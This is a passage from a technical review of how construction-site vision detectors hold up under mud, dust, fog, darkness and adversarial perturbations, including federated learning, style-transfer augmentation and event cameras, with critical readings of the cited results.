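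One model, Mask2Former, was trained on labelled images with every kind of dirt at every distance. With the plate against the lens, it scored 41.1% mIoU through clean glass, 39.5% through water and 27.4% through mud. With the plate 5 cm away, it scored 40.3% through clean glass and 17.3% through mud. The comparison is approximate because each scene got only one kind of dirt, so the averages cover different scenes. Still, even though the training images included real mud, the model's score through mud was a third lower than through clean glass with the plate against the lens, and more than half lower with the plate 5 cm away.

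The distance probably matters because mud farther from the lens is less blurred, so at 5 cm a splash can completely block part of the view instead of dimming a wide area. Many site cameras sit behind a protective window, so tests with dirt directly on the lens may understate the harm from mud.

A second model, SoMA, was never trained on dirty images, but it builds on a much larger network pretrained on a vast and varied set of images. It scored 36.1% through mud at 0 cm and 22.5% at 5 cm, better than Mask2Former both times. Here a stronger starting network helped more than training on muddy images, though the experiment does not show how much SoMA would have gained from that training too.

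The ConstScene table shows the same pattern. Without any augmentation, SegFormer-B5 scored 35 points higher than SegFormer-B0, about twice the largest gain from augmentation. B5 has 84.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and B0 has 3.7 million. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* tested detectors on simulated traffic scenes with increasing amounts of mud. Every detector performed worse, and the smaller variants were more sensitive. This is a problem for machine makers, because small models are better suited to an excavator's onboard computer.

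Training on one set of dirty images also transfers imperfectly to another. The supplement to *CLP* (2026) compares restoration models, which try to clean up images, after training on CLP and on an older collection of lens dirt. On CLP's mud images, one model scored 2.55 decibels lower when trained on the older collection, or about 1.8 times the squared error per pixel. A second model lost only 0.37 decibels. The older collection has dirt at a single distance from the lens, which may be why models trained on it do worse with dirt at other distances.

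### Sharing a model instead of the images

No single site has every kind of dirt, and owners are reluctant to let their pictures leave the site. Mohammadi and colleagues tried to get round this with federated learning, in which sites share a model's weights and keep the images to themselves. A central server sends the same starting model to every site. Each site trains its copy on its own images and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

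w = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3.

If three sites return 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for one weight, the new shared value is 0.4. The server averages all the weights this way, sends the result back, and the next round begins. In the experiment, each site went through its images once per round for 100 rounds.

The three sites were simulated from ConstScene. The first had 1,985 images, mostly clear. The second represented a dusty, bumpy site and had 1,087 images. These came mainly from a pool of 37 real dusty images and 1,000 clear ones with artificial motion blur, so the site was almost entirely a test of blur. The third had 1,093 images, mostly from a pool of images with real or artificial lens dirt. Mohammadi and colleagues tested on 348 unaltered images, 348 with artificial dirt and 348 with artificial motion blur.

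The shared model, a U-Net with ResNet18, scored 56.37% mIoU. Models trained at a single site scored 53.77%, 52.08% and 51.94%. The shared model's 2.6-point lead over the best of these is a modest but useful gain for a site that would otherwise train alone.

The paper also reports an improvement of up to 4.4 points over "centralized" training, which normally means training one model on all the sites' pooled images. But the results table has no such model, and 4.4 points matches the gap between the shared model and the weakest single-site model (56.37 − 51.94 = 4.43). The comparison needs a model trained on the pooled images because the shared model learned indirectly from 4,165 images, while each single-site model learned from fewer than 2,000. The experiment supports the claim that the three sites get better results by training together than separately, but it can't show that averaging weights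 is as good as pooling images, let alone better.

Among the single-site models, the one trained on the clear site oddly did best and the one trained on the muddy site did worst, even though two thirds of the test images had artificial dirt or blur. The clear site had almost twice as many images, which may have mattered more than how closely the training images matched the degraded test images. Separate scores for clear, dirty and blurred images would settle this, but the paper reports only overall scores. It also doesn't identify any test images as having real mud on the lens.

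### Borrowing dust and darkness from other photographs

Cut-out holes and random noise only crudely imitate a building site at dusk. *Personal Protective Equipment Detection in Extreme Construction Conditions* (Ding and Luo, 2023) creates more elaborate imitations with neural style transfer, a technique best known for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting. Here, the style comes from a photograph of fog, dust, rain, low light or intense light, and is applied to an ordinary photograph of workers. One network summarises the colours and textures of the style photograph as a list of numbers. A second network redraws the workers to match those numbers while keeping the shapes in place, so the original boxes around helmets and vests still fit.

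The method is attractive because it can produce many more training images without new labels. Ding and Luo had 1,566 labelled training photographs and collected 100 weather photographs from the internet, 20 for each condition. Combining them at six strengths of the effect could give 1,566 × 100 × 6 = 939,600 different training images. The network's makers suggest strengths between 0 and 1, but the results at the lower settings looked almost the same as the originals, so the team chose the strengths by eye and went up to 2.

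They used the images to train YOLOv5, a fast detector that finds all the objects in a picture in one pass, and called the result NST-YOLOv5. For each training batch, they randomly chose a condition, a weather photograph and a strength, or sometimes left the images unaltered. The style networks are needed only in training, so the finished detector runs as fast as an ordinary YOLOv5. For testing, they also collected and labelled 101 real photographs of workers in the five conditions.

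The scores below are mAP for workers, vests and helmets, with a box counting as correct at an IoU of 0.5.

| Training images for YOLOv5 | Normal test images | Synthetic bad conditions | Real bad conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 83.2% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| With conventional image processing | 84.9% | 59.4% | 54.0% |
| With style transfer | 86.4% | 72.3% | 61.2% |

Style transfer added 21.5 points on synthetic images and 11.0 on real photographs. The result on real photographs is the better measure, because the synthetic test images came from the same process as the training images. The ordinary detector had lost 33 points on the real photographs, so style transfer recovered about a third of the loss. Conventional image processing added only 3.8 points on the same photographs. Under a stricter rule for matching boxes, it added 0.3 points, while style transfer added 8.3.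 Two older detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, improved by 6 and 10 points on the real photographs when trained on the same kind of synthetic images.

An average AP of 61.2% does not support Ding and Luo's claim that their detector finds almost all objects of interest and comes very close to a human. Detection was weakest for vests, for which AP on the real photographs rose only from 38.8% to 43.2%, compared with a rise from 58.6% to 75.8% for workers and from 53.4% to 64.8% for helmets. This may be because a vest is mostly a patch of bright colour, and dust and darkness obscure colour before they obscure a person's outline. A system that reports workers without vests would raise false alarms, since it would treat a vest it failed to detect as a violation.

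There are only 101 real photographs for five conditions, and no separate scores for each, so a good result in fog could hide a bad one in dust. The photographs came from the internet, where people tend to post striking pictures, so they may look quite different from what a fixed camera records in dull, dusty weather.

It is also uncertain how much the resemblance to weather matters. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) had already used style transfer on detectors' training images, with textures from randomly chosen paintings. The aim was to vary texture so much that a network has to rely on other cues, an approach that had made image classifiers much more robust to corruption. Part of the gain in NST-YOLOv5 may have the same cause. Ding and Luo could have tested whether realistic fog was necessary by training another copy on images restyled with paintings and comparing the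 two on the 101 photographs.

### Correcting the picture before detection

At the end of their paper, Ding and Luo wished for a detector that would first remove the effects of bad conditions from the image. A year later, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented such a detector, UIA-YOLOv5, in *Robust object detection in extreme construction conditions*. It adjusts each image to make its content clearer and then passes it to YOLOv5. They trained the whole system on a mixture of ordinary photographs and style-transfer images.

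An earlier system, IA-YOLO, learns such corrections. *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) puts six adjustable filters in front of a detector, one each for fog, colour balance, brightness, contrast, tone and sharpness. A small network computes 15 settings for the filters from a reduced copy of the image, 256 × 256 pixels. The filters then process the full-size image, and the detector runs on the result.

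The small network learns only from the detector's errors. If a different setting would have produced a better box around a person, training moves the setting in that direction. Earlier approaches instead trained a separate restoration program against clean versions of the same pictures, but an image that looks better to people is not always easier for a detector to use. During training, Liu and colleagues added artificial fog or darkness to a random two thirds of the images, so the network also had to learn when to change an image very little.

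The brightness filter raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power. With a power of 0.5, a worker at 0.04 against a wall at 0.01 becomes 0.2 against 0.1, which increases the difference from 0.03 to 0.1. The fog filter estimates the fraction of the object's light that got through and reverses the haze formula, which involves dividing by that fraction. This also amplifies noise. In the dust described earlier, where 5% of the light from a person 30 metres away gets through, 2 grey levels of sensor noise become 40. Correction therefore helps most in moderate haze and dim light.

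To test UIA-YOLOv5 on real scenes, Ding and colleagues assembled ExtCon, a set of 506 construction images with 13 kinds of labelled object. The system's mAP on these images was 8.21% higher than an ordinary YOLOv5's, and the two performed the same on normal images. The second result matters because a site manager would hesitate to give up accuracy on clear days to improve it on a few foggy ones. In the Valeo experiment with generated dirt, training on soiled images lowered performance on clean ones by 4.5 points.

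The 8.21% reflects the combined effect of the style-transfer images and the correction. NST-YOLOv5 was tested on different photographs and different objects, so its higher figure of 11 points does not show that correction made things worse. A fair comparison would require testing three detectors on ExtCon: one with style transfer, one with correction, and one with both.

Support for the combination comes from outside construction. *SDNIA-YOLO* (2024) combines style-transfer training with learned correction in a general-purpose detector and reports mAP gains of at least 15% over YOLOv3 on real photographs taken in fog and in low light. The fog collection, RTTS, has 4,322 images, so this result rests on far more evidence than 101 or 506 photographs provide. However, its objects are people, bicycles, cars, buses and motorcycles in fog, so it does not test detection in dust on a building site.

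### Construction studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tested these gains less than one might hope. For *Deep Learning Enabled Computer Vision Model for Automated Safety Compliance*, Mohy, Bassioni and colleagues (2025) collected 55,594 images in 28 safety categories, about 95% of them from the web, and augmented them with random crops, mirror images and colour changes. Their modified YOLOv8 found 79% of the labelled objects in their own test images, compared with 69% for the standard version. They suggest that one of its components makes the model more robust to changes in lighting and dust. But they report no scores for dark or dusty images, so the improvement could have come entirely from clear ones. They also identified poor lighting as a contributor to accidents in their analysis of US accident reports, but did not include it among the 28 categories.

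A better basis for testing appeared in September 2026. Duong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision*, took 3,109 real construction scenes and made 11 altered versions of each, 34,199 images in all. The versions cover rain, snow, fog, night, bad weather at night and a more distant view. Since every altered image has a clear partner, a researcher can measure how many workers a detector loses when only the weather changes, which the ConstScene and ExtCon scores cannot show. (Duong and colleagues list ExtCon as synthetic, but Ding and colleagues describe it as a real-world test set, and the synthetic images were for training.)

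Duong and colleagues checked their images with a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. In 82% of cases, the altered image was closer than its clear original to real photographs of the same condition. The night, fog and snow images matched best. Images of rain at night were slightly farther from real rain than the clear originals were, and heavy rain gave mixed results. A detector trained on all 11 versions may therefore learn from unrealistic rain.

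The fog is also mild by the standards of a dusty site. The "heavy" setting has a visibility of 300 to 500 metres. At a visibility of 300 metres, β is 3.912/300, or 0.013 per metre, and about 68% of the light from a worker 30 metres away still reaches the camera, compared with 5% in the earlier dust cloud example. The team's choice of scenes also favours mild damage. For eight of the 11 conditions, including all three fog settings, they required each altered image to stay very similar to its original, and they dropped any scene that failed in any of the eight. This rule protects the labels by removing images in which the program had distorted a worker or a machine, but it may also remove images in which the weather hid a great deal.

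Duong and colleagues have not yet trained or tested a detector on the collection, and they recommend using it to supplement real photographs of bad conditions, not replace them. The collection has no versions with airborne dust, glare or a dirty lens. A researcher could add dust with the same haze formula and a larger β, since the program has already estimated the distance to every point in the scene. Mud is harder to add because its effect depends on where it sits on the glass and how far the glass is from the lens.

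## How far dirt and wear resemble adversarial perturbations

Salimi and colleagues class bad weather, poor lighting and shadow as black-box adversarial attacks, meaning attacks by someone who cannot see inside the model. Both works they cite for this are about deliberate attacks. One is a survey, and the other is an experiment in which a program searched for shadows that would mislead a model, whereas a crane's shadow is not chosen to mislead. The comparison is older than ConstScene. In *Adversarial Attacks On Computer Vision Algorithms Using Natural Perturbations*, Ramanathan, Pullum and colleagues (2018) used computer-generated fog to attack a person detector. They concluded that a vision program can tolerate most natural conditions and still fail in a small set of them.

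The claim that dirt and wear resemble adversarial perturbations could mean that the two produce similar errors, that these errors have the same cause in the model, or that one defence works against both. Each meaning needs its own evidence, since any of them could be true without the others.

### The distance to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the best argument for a shared cause. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The model gets images wrong in some regions of that space. Random noise moves an image to a random point some distance away, and the error rate is the share of those points that fall in one of these regions. An attacker instead moves the image straight towards the nearest one.

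Suppose that the boundary of the wrong region is flat, like a wall. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the image across. If the noise changes each number by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that part follows a bell curve with the same σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate μ therefore determines the distance d to the wall:

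d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the area under the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1%, it is −2.33. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.1, the decision boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away.

The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions, which here gives 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8. Almost all of that length runs parallel to the decision boundary and doesn't affect the model's answer. If a model misclassifies one noisy copy in a hundred, its nearest error is therefore only about 0.23 from the clean image, about 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 is about 0.15 grey levels per pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255, compared with about 25 for the noise. A person would see heavy grain in the noisy copy but no change in the image with the smaller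 perturbation.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula's accuracy. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error. On two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the prediction. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for an error with any wrong label found one at only 0.024, so the boundary is much closer in some directions than a single flat boundary would allow.

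Two other findings support the link between random noise and adversarial perturbations. Training on noisy images made networks somewhat harder to attack, and several published defences that had failed against attackers also did not improve robustness to random noise. However, a network trained to resist small perturbations of handwritten digits was only 78% accurate in noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. The perturbation-trained network seems to have learned to treat each pixel as black or white, which breaks the assumption that the decision boundary is flat.

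A theorem that Ford and colleagues use holds whatever the shape of the region of misclassified images. If a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of 0.23 of an error. The theorem applies to images that are already noisy, like those a camera takes in the dark.

Of the conditions on an industrial site, darkness fits this argument best, because sensor noise gives each pixel its own random error. Mud, dust and fog change neighbouring pixels together, which pushes the image in a few particular directions, so the errors they cause are little evidence of how close the boundary is in other directions. The direction of a change can matter more than its length. Adding 10 grey levels to every pixel value moves a 224 × 224 image by about 15, or 65 times the 0.23 in the example, and usually does little harm. Yin, Gontijo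 Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran tests on small photographs in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, and found that changes in brightness lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about one percentage point. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) similarly distinguishes adversarial perturbations, which are typically meaningless local noise, from fog or blur, whose structure spans the image.

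Thick, opaque mud on the camera is unlike an adversarial perturbation because it removes the evidence of a worker from the image. Even a model with ideal decision boundaries would miss the worker, as would a person looking at the screen. With an adversarial perturbation, a person can still see the worker, and the model's error comes from how it processes evidence that is still in the image.

### Accidents that look like attacks, and attacks that look like dirt

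Some accidental errors look just like the results of an attack. In tests by Ford and colleagues, JPEG compression reduced a network's accuracy on very noisy photographs from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the changes it made. In one case, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine". Nobody had chosen the compression to fool the network. Many site cameras also compress their video, so a detector that passed its tests on uncompressed noisy images might do much worse on site.

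Attacks can also look like dirt. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) put a mostly transparent sticker with six small dots on a camera lens. The dots appeared in the picture as faint, blurred spots, which a viewer would probably take for dust. Across five videos of 1,000 frames, each with a different sticker or object, the classifier named the object correctly in an average of 27% of frames and gave the wrong answer the team had chosen in 53%. It labelled a street sign a guitar pick in 605 of 1,000 frames.

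Dust would not steer a classifier towards an answer that someone picked in advance. Many harmless changes to an image, such as a rotation or an unusual crop, can make a classifier err without steering it in this way. However, Li and colleagues give no score for dots in random positions, so we can't tell from their experiment how much damage the same amount of ordinary dust would have done.

*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) compares random and adversarial arrangements of simulated raindrops on the lens. Without drops, the classifier got all the test images right. Its accuracy fell to 97% with randomly placed drops, 76% with a moderately harmful arrangement, and 40% with an arrangement found by a search program. Each figure seems to come from a single arrangement, so the 3-point loss from random drops is not a reliable average for rain, but the gap between that and the 60-point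 loss from the searched arrangement is still too large to ignore.

Worn objects give a similar result. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, trained a network on photographs of damaged and undamaged traffic signs until it could add realistic cracks, rust, fading and dirt to a clean sign. A program then searched for damage that would make a classifier misread the sign. The altered signs looked fairly natural. On average, 32 people rated their realism 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for real signs and 1.7 for signs with a shadow chosen to fool a classifier. Across eight classifiers, the damage caused misreadings in 91% of cases on one collection of signs and 93% on another.

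An ordinary classifier was right on 90.1% of photographs of signs with real damage. The error rate was therefore about one in ten for real wear, compared with about nine in ten for wear found by a search. The comparison is rough because the signs were different, but it suggests that the danger comes mostly from the search and little from the wear's realistic appearance. Safety vests, barriers and haul-road signs wear in the same ways, but no published study appears to have run this experiment on them. A vest, which has no printed symbol, may be more vulnerable than a sign.

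### What an average leaves out

Dirt does not target a model's weaknesses, so its expected effect is an average over all the patterns it might form, whereas an attacker can choose the worst one. If one splash pattern in 1,000 hides a worker and the others do no harm, the same model has an average error rate of 0.1% and a worst-case error rate of 100%.

Operators can't ignore the rare pattern, because a site has many cameras and they get many splashes. If 20 cameras each get ten new splashes a day, that makes 200 patterns a day, and a pattern with a one in 1,000 chance will turn up about every five days. The finding of Ramanathan and colleagues matters here because a detector that copes with most fog or dirt may still fail in a few conditions, and a site that runs all year will probably meet some of them.

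Mud on a camera also resembles the camera sticker in that it puts the same pattern on every frame. Random noise changes with every frame, so a detector that misses a worker in one frame may find them in the next. If noise hid the worker in 10% of frames, independently, the chance of missing them in five frames in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A patch of dried mud that covers the worker's place in the image hides them in all five. Wear on an object can last longer still. A faded vest looks faded on every camera at the site until somebody replaces it, though staff have time to notice because the change is slow.

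In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a program to shape simulated fog over aerial photographs so that classifiers would give a chosen wrong label. This worked for 97.67% of images in one collection and 99.93% in another. Fog shaped for one classifier also often fooled others, in up to 83.74% of cases. The team describes this as a practical threat, which seems doubtful for real fog, since nobody can arrange it to match a computed pattern. But the experiment shows that harmful patterns can be broad and soft as well as fine and grainy, so blurring or compressing an image to remove fine noise is not enough to stop an attacker.

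### Training against attackers and training against weather

Strict adversarial training includes a search. For each training image, a program looks for the change, within a set limit, that increases the current model's error most, and the model then trains on the changed image. As the model improves, the search has to find new weaknesses. In symbols, training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce

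average over images x of [ maximum over allowed changes z of L(θ, x, z) ],

where L is the size of the model's error on image x after change z. Data augmentation replaces the maximum with a random choice of z.

Salimi and colleagues describe their approach as adversarial training, but ConstScene's images contain real weather, real dirt or random alterations, none of them chosen to cause the most errors. Strict adversarial training would search each training image for the positions where the cut-out holes most increase the model's error. The looser usage is common. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" to describe further training on blurred or noisy photographs.

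The distinction matters because strict adversarial training can make a model worse in fog. Yin and colleagues compared several ways of training the same network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs. One method, AutoAugment, applies a varied mixture of image changes, but they removed the brightness and contrast changes because the test included those. The table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of damage.

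| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Photon noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Out of focus | 85% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |

Adversarial training helped a lot with noise, as the shared-cause argument predicts, and with Gaussian blur, which softens an image evenly. It did not help with poor focus or motion blur, which a loose lens and a vibrating mount produce. In fog it lowered accuracy by 17 points. Ford and colleagues had already found the same pattern. In the thickest fog, their adversarially trained network was 44% accurate, compared with 77% for the ordinary one. At the lowest contrast, it was 55% accurate, compared with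 86%.

Yin and colleagues explain this by the scale of the detail each kind of damage affects. Noise disturbs fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly change the broad pattern of light and dark. A network trained against small perturbations learns to ignore fine detail and rely more on the broad pattern, which fog alters.

The team's own test shows that this explanation is incomplete. They trained a network on random noise with the same mixture of broad and fine detail as fog. If scale were all that mattered, this should have helped in fog, but accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. This may be because fog pulls every pixel towards the same grey, whereas the noise added cloudy patterns unrelated to the scene.

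More recent results for weather are similar. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained classifiers to recognise traffic signs in snow and rain. In the heaviest rain, strict adversarial training gave 54.0% accuracy and ordinary training gave 57.9%. AugMix, which also mixes standard image changes, reached only 29.7%, so varying the training images is not enough to guarantee the success that AutoAugment had on CIFAR-10.

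The team did better with a network that had learned to add realistic weather to clean images. They either chose the weather at random or searched for the weather that hurt the classifier most. In the heaviest snow the two methods were about equal, at 76.1% for random weather and 75.8% for the search. In the heaviest rain, with the better of two training settings, random weather gave 66.1% and the search 70.2%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random weather for mild conditions because it gives similar results with much less computation. But the search's gain in heavy rain was statistically significant, and four points might be worth some extra training time for a machine that works among people. Keeping the search within realistic weather mattered most, since a search over arbitrary pixel changes, as in ordinary adversarial training, gave no benefit in rain.

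Irshad and colleagues found that training with realistic damage, selected by a search for patterns that fool the classifier, raised accuracy on real damaged signs from 90.1% to 95.4%. Training with standard image corruptions raised it to 93.4%. They didn't test the same realistic damage without the search, so the extra two points may come from the realism rather than the search. A classifier trained with the searched-for damage remained vulnerable to new attacks, misreading about half of the attacked signs in one collection and nearly two thirds in the other.

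Plain augmentation already gives models much of the robustness they need against fog and blur. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that a drone detector trained on foggy images beat the ordinary version at every fog level, most of all in moderate fog, but did about 9% worse in clear skies. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), blurring just 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy under the strongest blur from about 20% to over 80%. However, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* found that training on blur brought almost no benefit against noise, and vice versa. A construction firm that wants a model to cope with mud therefore has to include mud, or something very like it, in the training images.

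Adversarial training does not always harm performance under natural conditions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with changed data, but it also describes specific cases where adversarial perturbations help with both. A site would have to test whether its own case is one of these.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against the worst case as overly conservative. It proposes probabilistic robustness, a compromise between the average and the worst case in which a model must be right for nearly all changes of a given kind. This standard suits dirt well. A firm could require that a detector find a worker under 999 of 1,000 random splash patterns, then decide whether one failure in 1,000 is acceptable given how many cameras it has and how often it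 cleans them. The requirement would have to exclude patterns that hide the worker completely.

The evidence supports a shared cause for errors from adversarial perturbations and errors from sensor noise, but much less so for errors from fog, mud or wear. Dirt and wear can look like adversarial perturbations, but this mostly helps an attacker who wants a sticker to pass for dust. The idea that one defence works against both has the weakest support. A supplier's claim that its model is adversarially trained gives a site no reason to expect better results in dust and some reason to check for worse ones. A good score on muddy images also does not show that the model can withstand an attacker who chooses where the mud goes.

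## Detection at night and under floodlights: ordinary cameras and event cameras

Construction often takes place in low light. Road crews work at night to avoid traffic, concrete pours start before dawn, and tunnels have only work lamps. In these conditions, ordinary cameras produce images with noise and motion blur, and floodlights add glare.

Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, tested whether an event camera performs better than an ordinary one. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. Unlike a thermal camera or LiDAR, it depends on visible light in the scene.

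### What an event camera records

An ordinary camera exposes its pixels for a set time and delivers a complete image, often 30 times a second. In an event camera, each pixel stores the logarithm of the light level at its last report and keeps comparing the current level with it. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, describe the rule for a new report, which amounts to

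|ln I(t) − ln I(t₀)| ≥ C.

I(t) is the light on the pixel now, I(t₀) is the light when it last sent an event, and C is a threshold. When the change reaches C, the pixel sends a new event with its position, the time and whether the light rose or fell.

Each pixel in an event camera responds to ratios because it tracks the logarithm of the light reaching it. With a threshold of 25%, it sends an event when the light rises from 100 units to 125, or from 1 to 1.25. Suppose a vest reflects 40% of the light and the ground behind it 10%. As the edge of the vest passes a pixel, the light changes by a factor of four, enough for about six events (ln 4 / ln 1.25 ≈ 6.2). Dimming the floodlights to a tenth of their brightness leaves that factor unchanged, so an ideal event camera would record the same events.

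Manufacturers often quote a dynamic range of 120 decibels for event cameras, compared with about 60 decibels for good ordinary cameras. Dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest and weakest light a sensor can handle, expressed in decibels as 20·log₁₀(I_max/I_min). So 60 decibels is a ratio of 1,000 to 1, and 120 decibels is a million to 1.

The larger figure depends on where the range starts and how it is defined. Prophesee (2026), which makes the event camera in Feng and Zhou's data, guarantees its imaging characteristics only down to 5 lux. The distributor's page, 1stVision's *Prophesee Metavision® EVK4*, gives the range from 5 to 100,000 lux as just over 86 decibels, a ratio of 20,000 to 1. The range exceeds 120 decibels only if it starts at 0.08 lux. According to *Event Vision Sensor* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one common definition requires 99.9% of pixels to respond to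 a 27.5% change in light, while another requires only half of them to respond to an 80% change.

If the camera, the worker and the lamps are all steady, I(t) equals I(t₀) and the pixels register no change. The worker then effectively vanishes, as *LiteEvent-AE* (2026) puts it. The remaining events may be mostly sensor noise, according to *Selective Event Evidence and Persistent Temporal Priors for Event-Based Point Tracking* (2026). In low light, most of that noise comes from the random arrival of photons and is more than 50 times as dense as other kinds (*NEC-Diff*, 2026).

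### The comparison on real recordings

Feng and Zhou used the PEOD dataset, which Cui, Liu and colleagues (*PEOD*, 2025) recorded through a car's windscreen in and around a city. A beam splitter sent half the light to an event camera and half to an ordinary one, and software aligned the two images pixel by pixel, so a box around a car in one image also fits the car in the other. The labels cover cars, people, buses, trucks, two-wheelers and three-wheelers.

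The test set has 11,659 labelled frames. Feng and Zhou classed 8,161 of them as low light because at least 95% of the pixels had a grey value below 30 out of 255. They compared three event-based detectors:

- SMamba discards parts of the input where events look like isolated noise. It had no earlier training on other data.
- SATE stores information from earlier moments at fine as well as coarse scales, which should help with small, fast objects. It also started from scratch.
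- EvRT-DETR is an image detector adapted to events, with a memory added. It had earlier training on another event collection.

Each received the events from the 33 milliseconds before a labelled frame, stacked into an image-like array. For the ordinary camera, Feng and Zhou fine-tuned YOLOv8x, a large detector already trained on everyday photographs, on 59,628 frames from the same collection. The table gives AP in percent, averaged over the classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 upwards.

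| Test frames | Number | Ordinary camera | SMamba | SATE | EvRT-DETR | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 8,161 | 21.3 | 19.4 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Overexposed | 681 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Well lit | 2,817 | 39.7 | 30.7 | 33.1 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| All | 11,659 | 27.1 | 22.4 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 33.3 |

In low light, the best event-camera detector scored 5.9 points higher than the ordinary camera. Part of that lead arose because Feng and Zhou ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.1, and YOLOv8x gives correct boxes lower confidence. When they counted every box, the lead shrank to 3.2 points (27.7 against 24.5), and the ordinary camera moved ahead on well-lit frames.

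Detecting people matters most to a site. In low light, EvRT-DETR detected 69% of people from event-camera data, compared with 38% for the ordinary camera, counting boxes with a confidence of at least 0.3. For people who filled fewer than 1,024 pixels, the shares were 30% and 3%. A person 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide is that small beyond about 170 metres with PEOD's 25 mm lens, or just over 50 metres with an 8 mm lens, which takes in much more of a site. Beyond those distances, even the event camera would miss most workers.

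False alarms could also be a problem. Only 22% of EvRT-DETR's boxes with a confidence above 0.1 were correct, compared with 78% for the ordinary camera. A site would need a higher confidence cut-off, which would also remove some correct detections.

### Late fusion

Late fusion combines the finished detections of two sensors, so neither model needs new training. Feng and Zhou's version has four steps:

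1. YOLOv8x processes the ordinary frame, and EvRT-DETR processes the events that end at the same moment.
2. The program enlarges EvRT-DETR's boxes, because that detector works at half resolution.
3. It puts all the boxes into one list.
4. Where two boxes of the same class overlap with an IoU above 0.6, it keeps the one with the higher confidence.

If both detectors mark the same person, with confidences of 0.5 and 0.7, the method keeps the 0.7 box. If only one detector marks a person, the method keeps that box. It can therefore find people whom one sensor missed, but it can't remove a false alarm from either.

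The 33.3 AP for fusion covers all 11,659 frames, including the bright ones, so it isn't comparable with the low-light figures of 27.2 and 21.3. On low-light frames, fusion scored 27.8, only 0.6 points above the event camera alone. Fusion helped more in good light, where the ordinary camera provided more useful information.

In Feng and Zhou's own figures, YOLOv8x scored 37.8 on overexposed frames before any training on PEOD, well above fusion's 26.0, although they describe fusion as the best option in every lighting condition. Training on mostly dark frames seems to have harmed YOLOv8x's performance. The comparison is rough because the original model had no class for three-wheelers, but a site with floodlights should test that model before replacing it.

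They also suggest adding fusion to existing camera systems, which works only if the two cameras have nearly the same viewpoint. If the cameras sit side by side and software has aligned their pictures for distant objects, a worker 0.6 metres wide appears shifted between the pictures by the distance between the lenses. With the lenses 15 centimetres apart, two perfect boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6, and any wider gap leaves two boxes for one worker.

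### Darkness, motion and noise

The dark and bright frames in PEOD show different streets, so Feng and Zhou also simulated darkness in six brighter sequences. At an eighth of the light, detection with the ordinary camera kept 87% of its average precision, because amplification made up for most of the loss. At 1/128 of the light, it kept 18%. EvRT-DETR, which uses event-camera data, kept at least 77% when the simulation assumed that darkness only removed events, but as little as 33% when it assumed that the sensor's noise stayed constant.

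EvRT-DETR's AP fell most when events were missing and noise was added. With 30% of the events left, AP fell from 42.7 to 29.9. Noise alone, about one false event for every ten real ones, lowered it to 38.4. Both together lowered it to 13.9, because there was then one false event for every three real ones.

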